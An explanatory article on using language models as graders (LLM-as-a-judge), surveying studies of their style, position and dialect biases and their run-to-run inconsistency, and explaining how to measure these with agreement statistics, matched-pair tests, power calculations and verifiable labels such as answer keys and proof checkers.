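# Bias and inconsistency in AI judges, and when verifiable labels should replace them

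## How AI judges grade, and what a verifiable label is

A model judge is a language model that scores or ranks text. Some judges are general-purpose models that follow an evaluator's instructions, and others are trained to grade. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Developers use judges to compare chatbots and to train new ones, researchers have tried them on school-leaving essays, and a large AI conference has placed their reviews alongside those of human referees. The main automatic alternative is a verifiable label, which is a verdict based on something outside the grader's opinion, such as an answer key, a program's tests, a proof checker or a recorded outcome.

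### One answer, two graders

Two students solve the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One writes that subtracting 5 from both sides gives 2x = 8, and that dividing by 2 gives x = 4. The other writes "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", divides by 2, and finishes with "boom x = 4".

The answer key for this question is a single number, 4. A short program finds the final value in each student's answer and passes both students because both values match the key. Nothing else in the text affects the result, so a student who reached 4 through two mistakes that cancelled out would also pass. A model judge reads the question, the instructions and the whole answer, then generates a score. Any word in the answer, including "boom", can change that score.

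In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then reworded each one informally without changing its content. Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the answers from 1 to 10 under an explicit instruction not to penalise informal language. Llama took off an average of 0.35 points for informality on the maths answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the essays it took off 1.90 points and Qwen took off 1.20. The study is small, with 20 questions per subject, and both models are now old. Still, the penalty was largest on essays, which can't have an answer key, and small in the subjects that can.

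### The forms of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to set up a judge: it can score a single answer, choose between two, or grade with the help of a reference answer. The other two usual methods are grading with a rubric and scoring with a reward model.

The simplest method is to score a single answer. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives its reasoning first, then a single whole-number rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity combined. An accurate but unclear answer and a clear answer with a mistake can both get a 6, and the evaluator can't tell them apart from the score. Zheng and colleagues also warned that single scores may miss small differences between answers, and that they probably shift more than comparisons do when someone replaces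 the judge model.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This works well when the answers are similar in quality, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models. Fifty models require 1,225 comparisons per question, while scoring each answer separately requires only fifty scores. One answer also has to come first, and this irrelevant detail can influence the judge's choice.

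A rubric splits quality into criteria and attaches points to each. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) used an Estonian rubric, with separate instructions for the argument, the conclusion, sentence construction and punctuation. An introduction earns three points if, among other things, it states one clearly worded main claim or question, and none if it never states the problem. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) points out that most research on judges' faults, such as favouring longer answers, comes from pairwise comparisons, and that awarding points against fixed levels is a different task. That task is narrower, but a person or model still has to decide what counts as "clearly worded".

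In reference-guided grading, the judge sees a solution alongside the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten maths questions, presenting the answers in both orders. GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When told to solve the problem first, it failed in 6 trials, and when shown a solution it had produced separately, it failed in 3. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems on their own, but seeing a wrong answer misled it. However, *claimcheck* (2026), a paper on checking formal specifications, cites evidence that judges weigh a supplied reference against their existing beliefs instead of simply accepting it.

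A reward model learns from human choices between pairs of answers and then gives any new answer a single number. Its main use is in training other models. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) trains one for search tasks with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that turns differences in score into probabilities. If answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

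P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. The score also comes without reasons. If the people whose choices trained the model liked long answers, it will probably score long answers higher.

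### Where the practice came from and where it is used

Zheng and colleagues popularized AI judges with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on topics from travel writing to algebra. They collected answers from six models and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. On the first part of each question, GPT-4's choice matched the human choice 85% of the time, while two humans matched each other 81% of the time. This study is the source of the often-repeated finding that AI judges agree with people over 80% of the time.

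The figure excludes all ties, and it counts as a tie any comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. With those votes included, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where random guessing would score 33%. Agreement ranged from about 70% when the models were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were very unequal, so an evaluator who needs to separate two good models can expect agreement near 70%. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simple predictors that see only the surface form of the answers reproduce 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could therefore agree with people quite often by sharing their taste in presentation.

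None of this slowed adoption, mainly because the alternatives are expensive or don't exist. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes judges as a cheap and scalable substitute for human evaluators. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two of the best configurations cost between about a tenth of a cent and one and a half cents per comparison. Even *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024), which presents a benchmark built specifically to avoid judges, acknowledges that they are fast and can handle open-ended questions. A request for a travel blog about Hawaii, for example, has too many good answers for an answer key to list.

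AI judges are now used at most stages of AI development. The benchmark *TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests research-level proofs in theoretical computer science and accepts a written proof when at least two of three votes by GPT-5.5 pass it. In training, a judge's score can serve directly as the reward. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes a baseline in which OpenAI's o3-mini rates each response on a fixed scale and a linear formula converts the rating into a reward. If the rating is biased, training pushes the new model toward whatever the judge overrates. Safety testers also use judges, for example to decide whether a chatbot complied with a harmful request. Zheng and colleagues left safety out of their study; they expected that changing the prompt would be enough to cover it but did not test this.

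Peer review is the most contested use. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, which King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, call the largest deployment to date. In their own experiments, AI reviews were better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, reported much less favourable results from four models that reviewed the same 200 articles, all already published in journals such as Nature and Cell. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another did so for all of them. Both findings can be true because a review can be full of useful comments and still end in an arbitrary recommendation, which is the part that matters for an evaluation.

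### Construct, bias and inconsistency

Hamroun's result is an example of inconsistency, which occurs when the verdict on the same text changes between runs, prompts, orderings or judge models. Inconsistency can be detected without knowing what the articles deserved, since 17.5% and 100% can't both be right. Bias is harder to establish because someone has to decide what the grade is for.

An evaluation's construct is the quality it is meant to measure, such as mathematical understanding or usefulness to a user. Bias is a systematic shift in a judge's scores caused by a feature outside the construct. Jadhav and colleagues told their judges to grade content alone, so style was outside the construct and the 1.90-point deduction was a bias. In an exam of formal written English, the examiners might want the same deduction on the same essay.

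*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a test in which students read about a workplace or classroom conflict, such as two friends falling out over a project schedule, and explain how they would handle it. The test measures skills like teamwork, so spelling and vocabulary are irrelevant, although they would matter in a language test. One student's answer was written at roughly a twelfth-grade reading level. The researchers had a model rewrite it in short, plain sentences at about a second-grade level, and their scoring system gave both versions 4.6 out of 5. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and their system is more elaborate than a prompted judge. Language models identify features of each answer, and a statistical formula fitted to human ratings weights them. The example still shows that a scorer can be designed to be largely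 unaffected by the quality of the prose.

Chen and colleagues give the general rule that whether an edit should change the verdict depends on the criterion, not on the size of the edit. Making a casual sentence formal should not change the score if the judge is grading whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but it may if the judge is grading tone. Swapping "some" for "all" changes only one word but can make a sound claim unsound. Chen and colleagues also say that a valid judge must react when the quality it is meant to measure changes. A judge that gave every essay a 7 would be useless, even though it would be perfectly consistent and free of style bias.

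Usefulness is harder to measure, because presentation is plausibly part of it. Soumik built pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), and counted any overall preference between them as bias. Because bullet points may really help readers, Soumik also had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, but comparing a judge's preferences with those of the intended readers is a sensible way to decide how much of a preference reflects usefulness.

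### A score gap is not yet a bias

Suppose an AI judge gives essays by native English speakers an average score of 7.4 and essays by second-language writers an average of 6.6. The judge may be marking down unfamiliar phrasing. Or the second-language writers may have had less teaching in how to argue a case, so the lower scores reflect a real difference in what the test measures. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

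The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) makes this argument about university admissions tests. It quotes the testing profession's standards, under which group differences should prompt closer scrutiny for bias but "do not in themselves indicate that a testing application is biased or unfair". The statement likens critics of unequal results to people who blame a thermometer for global warming. That comparison assumes the thermometer works, which is what a bias test has to check.

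To test whether a judge penalizes phrasing, an evaluator can take one essay, change only the phrasing, and have the judge grade both versions. A consistent difference across such matched pairs can't come from schooling or ability. Equal average grades don't show that a judge is unbiased. The two groups would have tied if the second-language writers had argued better but lost their advantage to a penalty on phrasing.

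### Degrees of verifiability

Verifiable labels avoid much of this trouble, but some leave more to opinion than others. Proof checkers such as Lean are among the strictest sources of labels. Lean is a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that such exact tests exist only where people have set the rules beforehand, as in games, formal mathematics and programs with tests. Even these tests require some human judgment. For AlphaProof Nexus, an AI system whose proofs Lean checks, experts also reviewed the formal statements, because a valid proof doesn't answer the original question if that question was translated incorrectly.

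Some checks cover only part of a model's answer. In *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad combinatorics problems, a program tests whether the mathematical object a model constructs has the required properties. The program does not assess the accompanying proof, so a model can get one right and the other wrong.

A program that checks answers against a key has to recognise that 0.5 matches 1/2. Rule libraries such as Math-Verify do this by extracting the answer, allowing for rounding and testing whether two expressions are equal. According to *AutoVerifier* (2026), anyone can inspect these rules, but people have to keep extending them, and the rules still miss subtler equivalences. *CAPE* (2025) cites a finding that only 60.3% of maths problems have the single-term numerical answers that rules can check. The program also has to locate the answer in the response, so the score depends a little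 on how well the model follows instructions as well as on its maths, as White and colleagues acknowledge of their own benchmark.

A model can instead compare the student's expression with the key. The key still determines what is right, and the model decides only whether the two mean the same thing. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that different models agree closely on such right-or-wrong verdicts across fields as varied as medicine and economics, provided an expert has written the reference answer. Models that agree can still share a mistake, but a right-or-wrong verdict leaves much less room for taste than a score out of ten. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared the two approaches in training and found that a strong model checker matters most where the answers are hard to verify.

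*CAPE* would broaden the category further. It treats a property as verifiable if there is a fact of the matter, so it includes the logical validity of a reasoning step, as assessed by a trained model. This seems too broad. Whether a proof in *TCSAlgBench* is valid is a matter of fact, but the verdict comes from three votes by GPT-5.5, not from an answer key or proof checker. Those votes may well be right, but they are still a model judge's opinion and need the same testing as any other.

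## Measuring how consistent a judge is

An evaluator can measure a judge's consistency by having it grade the same answers repeatedly while changing one thing at a time. Each change needs a separate consistency score because the remedies differ. For example, extra runs don't correct a preference for whichever answer comes first.

| What changes | What stays the same | What to report |
|---|---|---|
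| Nothing (the judge runs again, at least three times) | Answers, order, prompt, model | How often two runs disagree |
| The order of the two answers | Answers, prompt, model | How often the verdict changes, and which position gains |
| The wording of the prompt | Answers, order, rubric, model | How often the verdict changes |
| The judge model | Answers, order, prompt | Agreement between judges, and the gap between their average scores |

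Rerunning a judge tests its consistency only if it generates a new reply each time. Some providers store replies and return the old one when the same request arrives again, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) therefore recommends at least three runs with caching switched off. When the prompt is reworded between runs, a paraphrase that adds a criterion creates a different test, as Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*. A fair rewording changes only things like the order of the score descriptions or the role the prompt gives the judge.

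### Agreement and chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that get the same verdict twice. It overstates consistency because even unrelated verdicts often match by chance.

Suppose a judge grades 100 answers twice, passes 70 of them each time, and gives the same verdict on 86. If the two runs were unrelated, both would pass an answer 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance alone therefore produces 58% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 42 points that the judge achieved:

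κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both runs passed 95% of answers, chance agreement would be 90.5%, so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of runs, even when some verdicts are missing, and can treat scores of 7 and 8 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 8. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 is good and about 0.67 is the minimum acceptable.

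Both statistics depend on the items as well as the judge, so a kappa is hard to interpret without the raw figures. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench. Raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the drop, can't explain all of it, because at their own estimate of one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their percentages leave out comparisons that humans called ties, while the kappas appear to include them, and this probably accounts for much of the gap.

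### Repeating the same judge

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench comparisons, with the same prompt and settings. Alpha was 0.265 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.507 for a compact version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of items. The judges were more consistent on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was faithful to its article, where alpha ranged from 0.33 to 0.79.

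*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used fewer questions and many more runs. Two inexpensive OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared pairs of answers to 29 questions, repeating every comparison 50 times. Yagubyan paired answers of similar quality, which makes this a hard test. On average, about 86% of a judge's runs matched its majority verdict. Two single runs would match each other less often than that. Consistency also varied by question. Around three in ten questions got the same verdict every time, while the verdicts on a few split almost evenly.

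The study also shows why it helps to change one thing at a time. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so some of the apparent randomness may come from the judge reacting to order. The first answer in the dataset always came from GPT-4o-mini, which makes it impossible to separate a preference for a position from a preference for that model's writing.

Setting a judge's temperature to zero can make it more consistent, but doesn't always remove the inconsistency. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. In Yagubyan's study, a temperature of zero cut the share of runs that differed from the majority from about 13% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 14% to 8% for GPT-4.1-mini. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four Gemini and Claude judges ten times at temperature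 zero. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% to 9.7% of pairwise verdicts, depending on the judge and benchmark. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences from the way cloud servers batch requests, but did not test this.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, 87.5% of the comparisons had the same result in all ten runs. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. These disagreements hardly affected Gemini's overall ranking of ten models, in which the top one, top three and top five never changed. A developer who averages hundreds of verdicts can therefore tolerate noise that would be unfair to a student whose single essay is near the pass mark.

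### Order, wording and the choice of judge

A judge can give almost perfectly repeatable verdicts and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so a judge with no order bias would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points from half, the largest order bias of the 21 judges, yet it also had the highest repeatability, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 0.2 points from half.

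The order of the answers matters more when the items are difficult for the judge. Swapping the answers changed 7.7% of Llama 3.3 70B's verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions with objectively correct answers. Across the 16 judges tested on both, the median rose from 9% to 17%, although two of the strongest models were more consistent on JudgeBench.

A judge's consistency also depends on the material, so an evaluator can't assume that its order effect on one benchmark will carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was Ayyagari's steadiest judge, and its order bias in the study by Norman and colleagues was a modest 4 points. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of news summaries, order affected its verdict on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same problem on only 142 pairs.

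Rewording the prompt also changes verdicts. Yagubyan tried two prompts with the same meaning on ten questions with each judge, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. The sample is small, but each majority came from 20 runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain all the changes. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges that grade AI agents' use of software tools, made a more drastic change by replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction. This lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement with the correct verdicts by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. With another judge and another set of answers, the effect of the format differed in size and sometimes in direction.

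Replacing the judge model often affects the results most. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions (76%, kappa 0.51). Each majority came from 50 runs, so most of this disagreement must come from stable differences between the models. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the judge accounts for about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting strategy does.

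In *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one judge. This was partly because the judges interpreted the criteria differently. GPT-4o Mini accepted an answer as faithful to its source only if the source stated the connection explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. The evaluator has to decide which reading is right and write it into the rubric, because more runs can't settle it.

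Kishore shows how to combine these sources of variation, using a method from educational testing called generalizability theory. The data are simulated, so the numbers say nothing about real judges, but the arithmetic applies to any. In the example, real differences between answers contribute a variance of 1.089. Four kinds of error change how the answers compare: 0.052 from prompts, 0.154 from models, 0.072 from particular combinations of prompt and model, and 0.108 from reruns. The reliability of a single score is the share of the total that is real:

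1.089 / (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108) = 0.74

An evaluator who only reran one judge with one prompt would have found an alpha of 0.93. Five runs raise reliability to 0.78, because they divide only the last error by five. Two prompts with each of two models take four calls instead of five and raise reliability to 0.88, because they reduce all four errors.

### Why averaging leaves bias

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time, and its errors in different runs are independent. A majority of three runs is wrong only if at least two of them are:

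3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If each of a judge's verdicts has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, taking the majority of three verdicts lowers the error rate to 2.8%. But if the judge misunderstands the same 10% of answers every time, the majority will still be wrong on 10%.

Real judges are somewhere in between. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took a majority vote of three runs on the summary task, Qwen3's accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, rose from 79.4% to 80.6%. If its errors had been independent across runs, accuracy would have risen to roughly 89%, so Qwen3 tended to repeat most of its mistakes.

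Averaging scores likewise reduces random variation but not bias. A judge might take half a point off every essay in informal English, while its scores also vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, about what Yagubyan measured on a ten-point scale. Averaging nine runs reduces that standard deviation to 0.2 points, but the essay still loses half a point. Majority voting can amplify a bias. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer 60% of the time because of its dialect, a majority of three runs fails it 65% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of runs increases.

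A more consistent judge can be less accurate. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, September 2026) tested two small models that run on a local computer, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people scored the same answers independently. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of answers and Qwen on 92.3%, but their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA's scores were on average 23 points too high, and Qwen's were 10 points too high.

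The human raters agreed unusually well (average correlation 0.97), so noise in their scores can't explain the result. However, both judges are small, old models, and every answer came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak. Stronger judges may well come closer to human scores.

### Consistency for different writers

There is little evidence on whether judges are less consistent for some groups of writers. In the repeated-run studies above, the judges graded text written by models, so there were no groups of writers to compare.

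In the closest evidence, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge the same correct answers in translation, across 25 languages in all. They treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, corrected for chance. Kappa averaged about 0.3 and was particularly low for languages with little training data.

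The kappas are low partly because every answer in the test was correct. A good judge would accept nearly all of them, which would make chance agreement very high. On one question-answering set, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of just 0.14. Those figures imply that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time, so mismatches did occur but were much rarer than the low kappa suggests.

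Agreement across languages is also different from agreement between runs. A judge could give each Telugu answer the same unfairly low score on every run, which would be consistent between runs but biased against Telugu. An evaluator can check whether a judge is less consistent for some groups of writers by calculating rerun disagreement separately for each group. The comparison should use answers with similar average scores, because verdicts probably change most often near the pass mark. A group with more borderline answers would get less stable grades even from a judge that treated everyone alike.

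## Testing a judge for bias with matched pairs

Suppose an evaluator wants to use matched pairs to find out whether a judge that grades maths explanations from 1 to 10 penalises informal English. The test has seven steps:

1. Name the feature that should not affect the grade, here informality, and explain why it lies outside the construct.
2. Write or collect pairs of explanations that differ only in formality.
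3. Check that the content of each pair matches and that the formality really differs.
4. Have the judge score every version separately, with the prompt and settings it will have in practice.
5. Compare the gap between versions with the gap between two runs on the same version.
6. Calculate the average difference within pairs and its uncertainty.
7. Count how many pass or fail decisions change, in each direction.

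The judge should never see the two versions together. If it did, it could grade them alike because they make the same argument, a comparison it couldn't make when grading a real student's work. The evaluator should also choose the feature before looking at any scores. Someone who tries twenty features and reports the largest gap will often report one that arose by chance.

### Editing real text or rewriting it with a model

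The most cautious way to make pairs is to edit real text by hand. In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues searched students' answers for four grammatical features of African American Vernacular English and kept 394 of 581 candidates after checking them. They then replaced only those features. One student's "they is in the same family" became "they are in the same family", while the misspelling "hudred" stayed in both versions.

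Edits this small almost certainly preserve the content, and the answers are real. But most of the corrected versions still contained other non-standard grammar or spelling. A judge that marked down the dialect as a whole could have marked down both versions equally, and the test would have shown no gap.

A language model can restyle thousands of whole texts, but it also makes changes nobody asked for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had told it to alter. If an evaluator compares a judge's scores for informal originals and formal rewrites, part of the difference may come from the corrected spelling.

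They fix this by having the model rewrite the informal answer twice, first into a formal version and then back into an informal one. The evaluator then compares the two rewrites. Neither contains the original typos, so the typos no longer affect the comparison. They built the method for reward models, but it works for any judge that gives a numerical score.

The double-rewrite method assumes that the unintended changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score doesn't depend on the feature under test. The first assumption may not hold for informality, because a model may add misspellings when it writes informally and remove them when it writes formally. Scoring the originals as well is a partial check. An original and its double rewrite should be equally informal, so if their average scores differ, the rewriting has changed something else that affects the judge.

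*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI peer review, used a simpler design with a similar advantage. One model wrote both versions of each paper from the same original, so neither was an untouched human text.

### Checking the pairs

If there is an answer key, the evaluator can confirm that both versions reach the same result. Longer texts need other checks. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, for each passage before and after rewriting and got similarities of 0.997 to 0.999. Such high scores don't rule out a change in meaning, since one altered claim in a long paper would hardly lower them.

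They also used AlignScore, a model that estimates whether one text supports the claims in another. Confidently worded rewrites scored 0.965 and hedged ones 0.895. When the researchers deleted hedging words such as "may" and "suggests", and words that express certainty, the hedged versions rose to 0.935, so the scores partly reflected the confident or hedged wording being tested. The remaining difference could mean that some hedged papers claimed slightly less than the originals. Automatic scores can't settle this, so a person should read a random sample of pairs without knowing which version the judge preferred.

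Counting can usually confirm that the feature changed. The hedged papers had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, and the confident ones had 0.8. The same experiment also compared phrasing typical of native and non-native writers, but those versions differed much less, scoring 63.9 and 58.0 on a standard measure of vocabulary diversity. If a judge grades such similar texts alike, it may be unbiased, or the difference may have been too small to reveal a bias.

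### Positive controls

A positive control separates these explanations. The evaluator tells the judge to reward the feature and reruns the test. If the gap still doesn't appear, the test couldn't have detected that kind of bias.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their AI reviewers to give substantial weight to linguistic style, then repeated the native and non-native comparison on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 scored the native-style version higher 1.2 times as often as the reverse under the ordinary prompt, and 6.8 times as often under the biased prompt. The ratio rose from 0.8 to 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1.1 to 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These judges could evidently detect the difference, so an inability to detect it doesn't seem to explain their lack of a clear preference under the ordinary prompt.

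The control worked for only four of the six reviewers. GLM4.7 favoured each version equally often even when told to weigh style, and Qwen3 VL's ratio of 1.7 could have arisen by chance. These two may have ignored the instruction, or their scores may have been too noisy, so finding no bias in them under the ordinary prompt is weak evidence that they are unbiased.

Passing the control doesn't prove that the test can detect a slight bias, because an explicit instruction probably produces a strong one. It also doesn't address how realistic the rewrites are. The non-native versions were all grammatical, publishable English, so the result doesn't extend to writing with frequent errors.

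### Comparing the gap with noise

In the peer-review experiment, the standard deviation of scores across repeated reviews of one paper ranged from 0.48 to 1.24 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the model. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.7, so a one-point gap on a single pair is weak evidence of bias.

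The evaluator can measure this noise by scoring one version of every text twice and analysing the two runs as if they were a matched pair. The average gap between the runs should be close to zero. If it isn't, something other than the text is changing the scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind.

An update to the judge can create a false difference between matched versions. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points. An evaluator who scored all the formal versions before such a change and all the informal ones after it would mistake the drop for a penalty on informal writing. Scoring both versions in random order over the same period, with a fixed model version,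 prevents this.

### A worked example

Suppose the evaluator has 200 pairs. The formal version scores 0.25 points higher on average, and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it applies equally to two versions of the same text:

standard error = 1.0 / √200 = 0.071

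95% interval = 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.071 = 0.11 to 0.39

The interval excludes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The penalty could still be as small as a tenth of a point or as large as four tenths.

Pairing makes this precision possible. Suppose the scores for each version have a standard deviation of 1.5, mostly because some explanations are better than others. An analysis that treated the two versions as unrelated groups would have a standard error of √(1.5²/200 + 1.5²/200) = 0.15. Its interval would run from −0.04 to 0.54, which includes zero, so the same data would look inconclusive. Subtracting within pairs removes the differences in quality that both versions share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it as a way to gain statistical power without collecting more data.

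The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewrites of one essay are not ten independent pairs, because anything unusual about the essay affects them all. The simplest solution is to average the differences for each essay and treat each average as one observation. Ignoring such groups can make a result look much more precise than it is. On a reading test where many questions shared a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

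### How many pairs are enough

The required number depends on the smallest gap that matters. Siedahmed and colleagues point out that 0.2 points on a question marked from 0 to 4 adds up to 5 points out of 100 over 25 questions, or about half a letter grade. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap² = 7.84 × 1.0² / 0.2² = 196 pairs.

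The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Halving the gap to 0.1 quadruples the number of pairs needed, to 784. With only 20 pairs and the same standard deviation, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect is 0.63. Jadhav and colleagues had only 20 maths questions, so the 0.35-point penalty they measured may still be real.

Repeated scoring can partly replace extra pairs. If a judge's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6, that noise contributes 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 of the total variance of 1.0. Averaging four runs of each version cuts the contribution to 0.18 and the total to 0.46, which reduces the number of pairs needed from 196 to about 90. But scoring those 90 pairs takes 720 calls to the judge, compared with 392 calls for 196 pairs scored once. Repetition makes sense when pairs are hard to write and extra calls are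 easy to run.

A small gap that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the judge is fair. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a gap would be tolerable, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.2 in either direction, an interval from −0.08 to 0.20 would just pass, and one from −0.10 to 0.30 would be inconclusive.

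### Counting changed decisions

An average gap of 0.25 points may affect nobody or many people, depending on how many scores lie near the pass mark. Suppose that 14 of the 200 explanations pass only in their formal version and 4 pass only in their informal version. The informal versions then get ten fewer passes, or 5% of the group. By a sign test, the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is about 3%.

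Reporting only the total of 18 would be misleading, because noise also changes decisions. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared native and non-native phrasing, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 11.1% of papers only in the native version and 10.9% only in the non-native one. Its decision changed on 22% of the papers, with almost no net advantage for either style.

The number of changed decisions also depends on the cutoff. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL gave papers average scores between about 7 and 8, far above the acceptance cutoff of 4.5, so their decisions almost never changed, whichever style they scored higher. A higher cutoff could have produced many more changes. The evaluator should use the cutoff that will apply in practice, and test others if it might change.

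### When pairs are impossible

Some features can't be edited in isolation. It's hard, for example, to change how a second-language writer organises an argument without changing the argument itself. The alternative is to compare different people whose ability has been measured independently. When groups of equal ability still score differently on a question, educational testers call the gap differential item functioning.

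Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?*, applied this to 15,000 American school pupils learning English. Human raters had graded their spoken answers, and the researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to grade transcripts. They sorted the pupils into ten levels by their results in listening, reading and writing. Leaving out the speaking scores kept any bias in those scores from affecting the match. They then compared each first-language group with Spanish speakers at the same level:

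z = Σ (share of the group at each level × difference in mean score at that level) / SD

Suppose 60% of a group is at a lower level, where it scores 0.3 points below the comparison group, and 40% is at a higher level, where it scores 0.2 below. The weighted difference is −0.26, and dividing it by a standard deviation of, say, 1.3 gives a z of −0.20. The researchers followed a convention in which an effect is weak below 0.17 in either direction and strong at 0.25 or more, so this one is moderate. In the real data for grades 9 to 12, the effect averaged 0.196 in size with human raters and 0.025 more with BERT, so BERT added very little to the existing gap.

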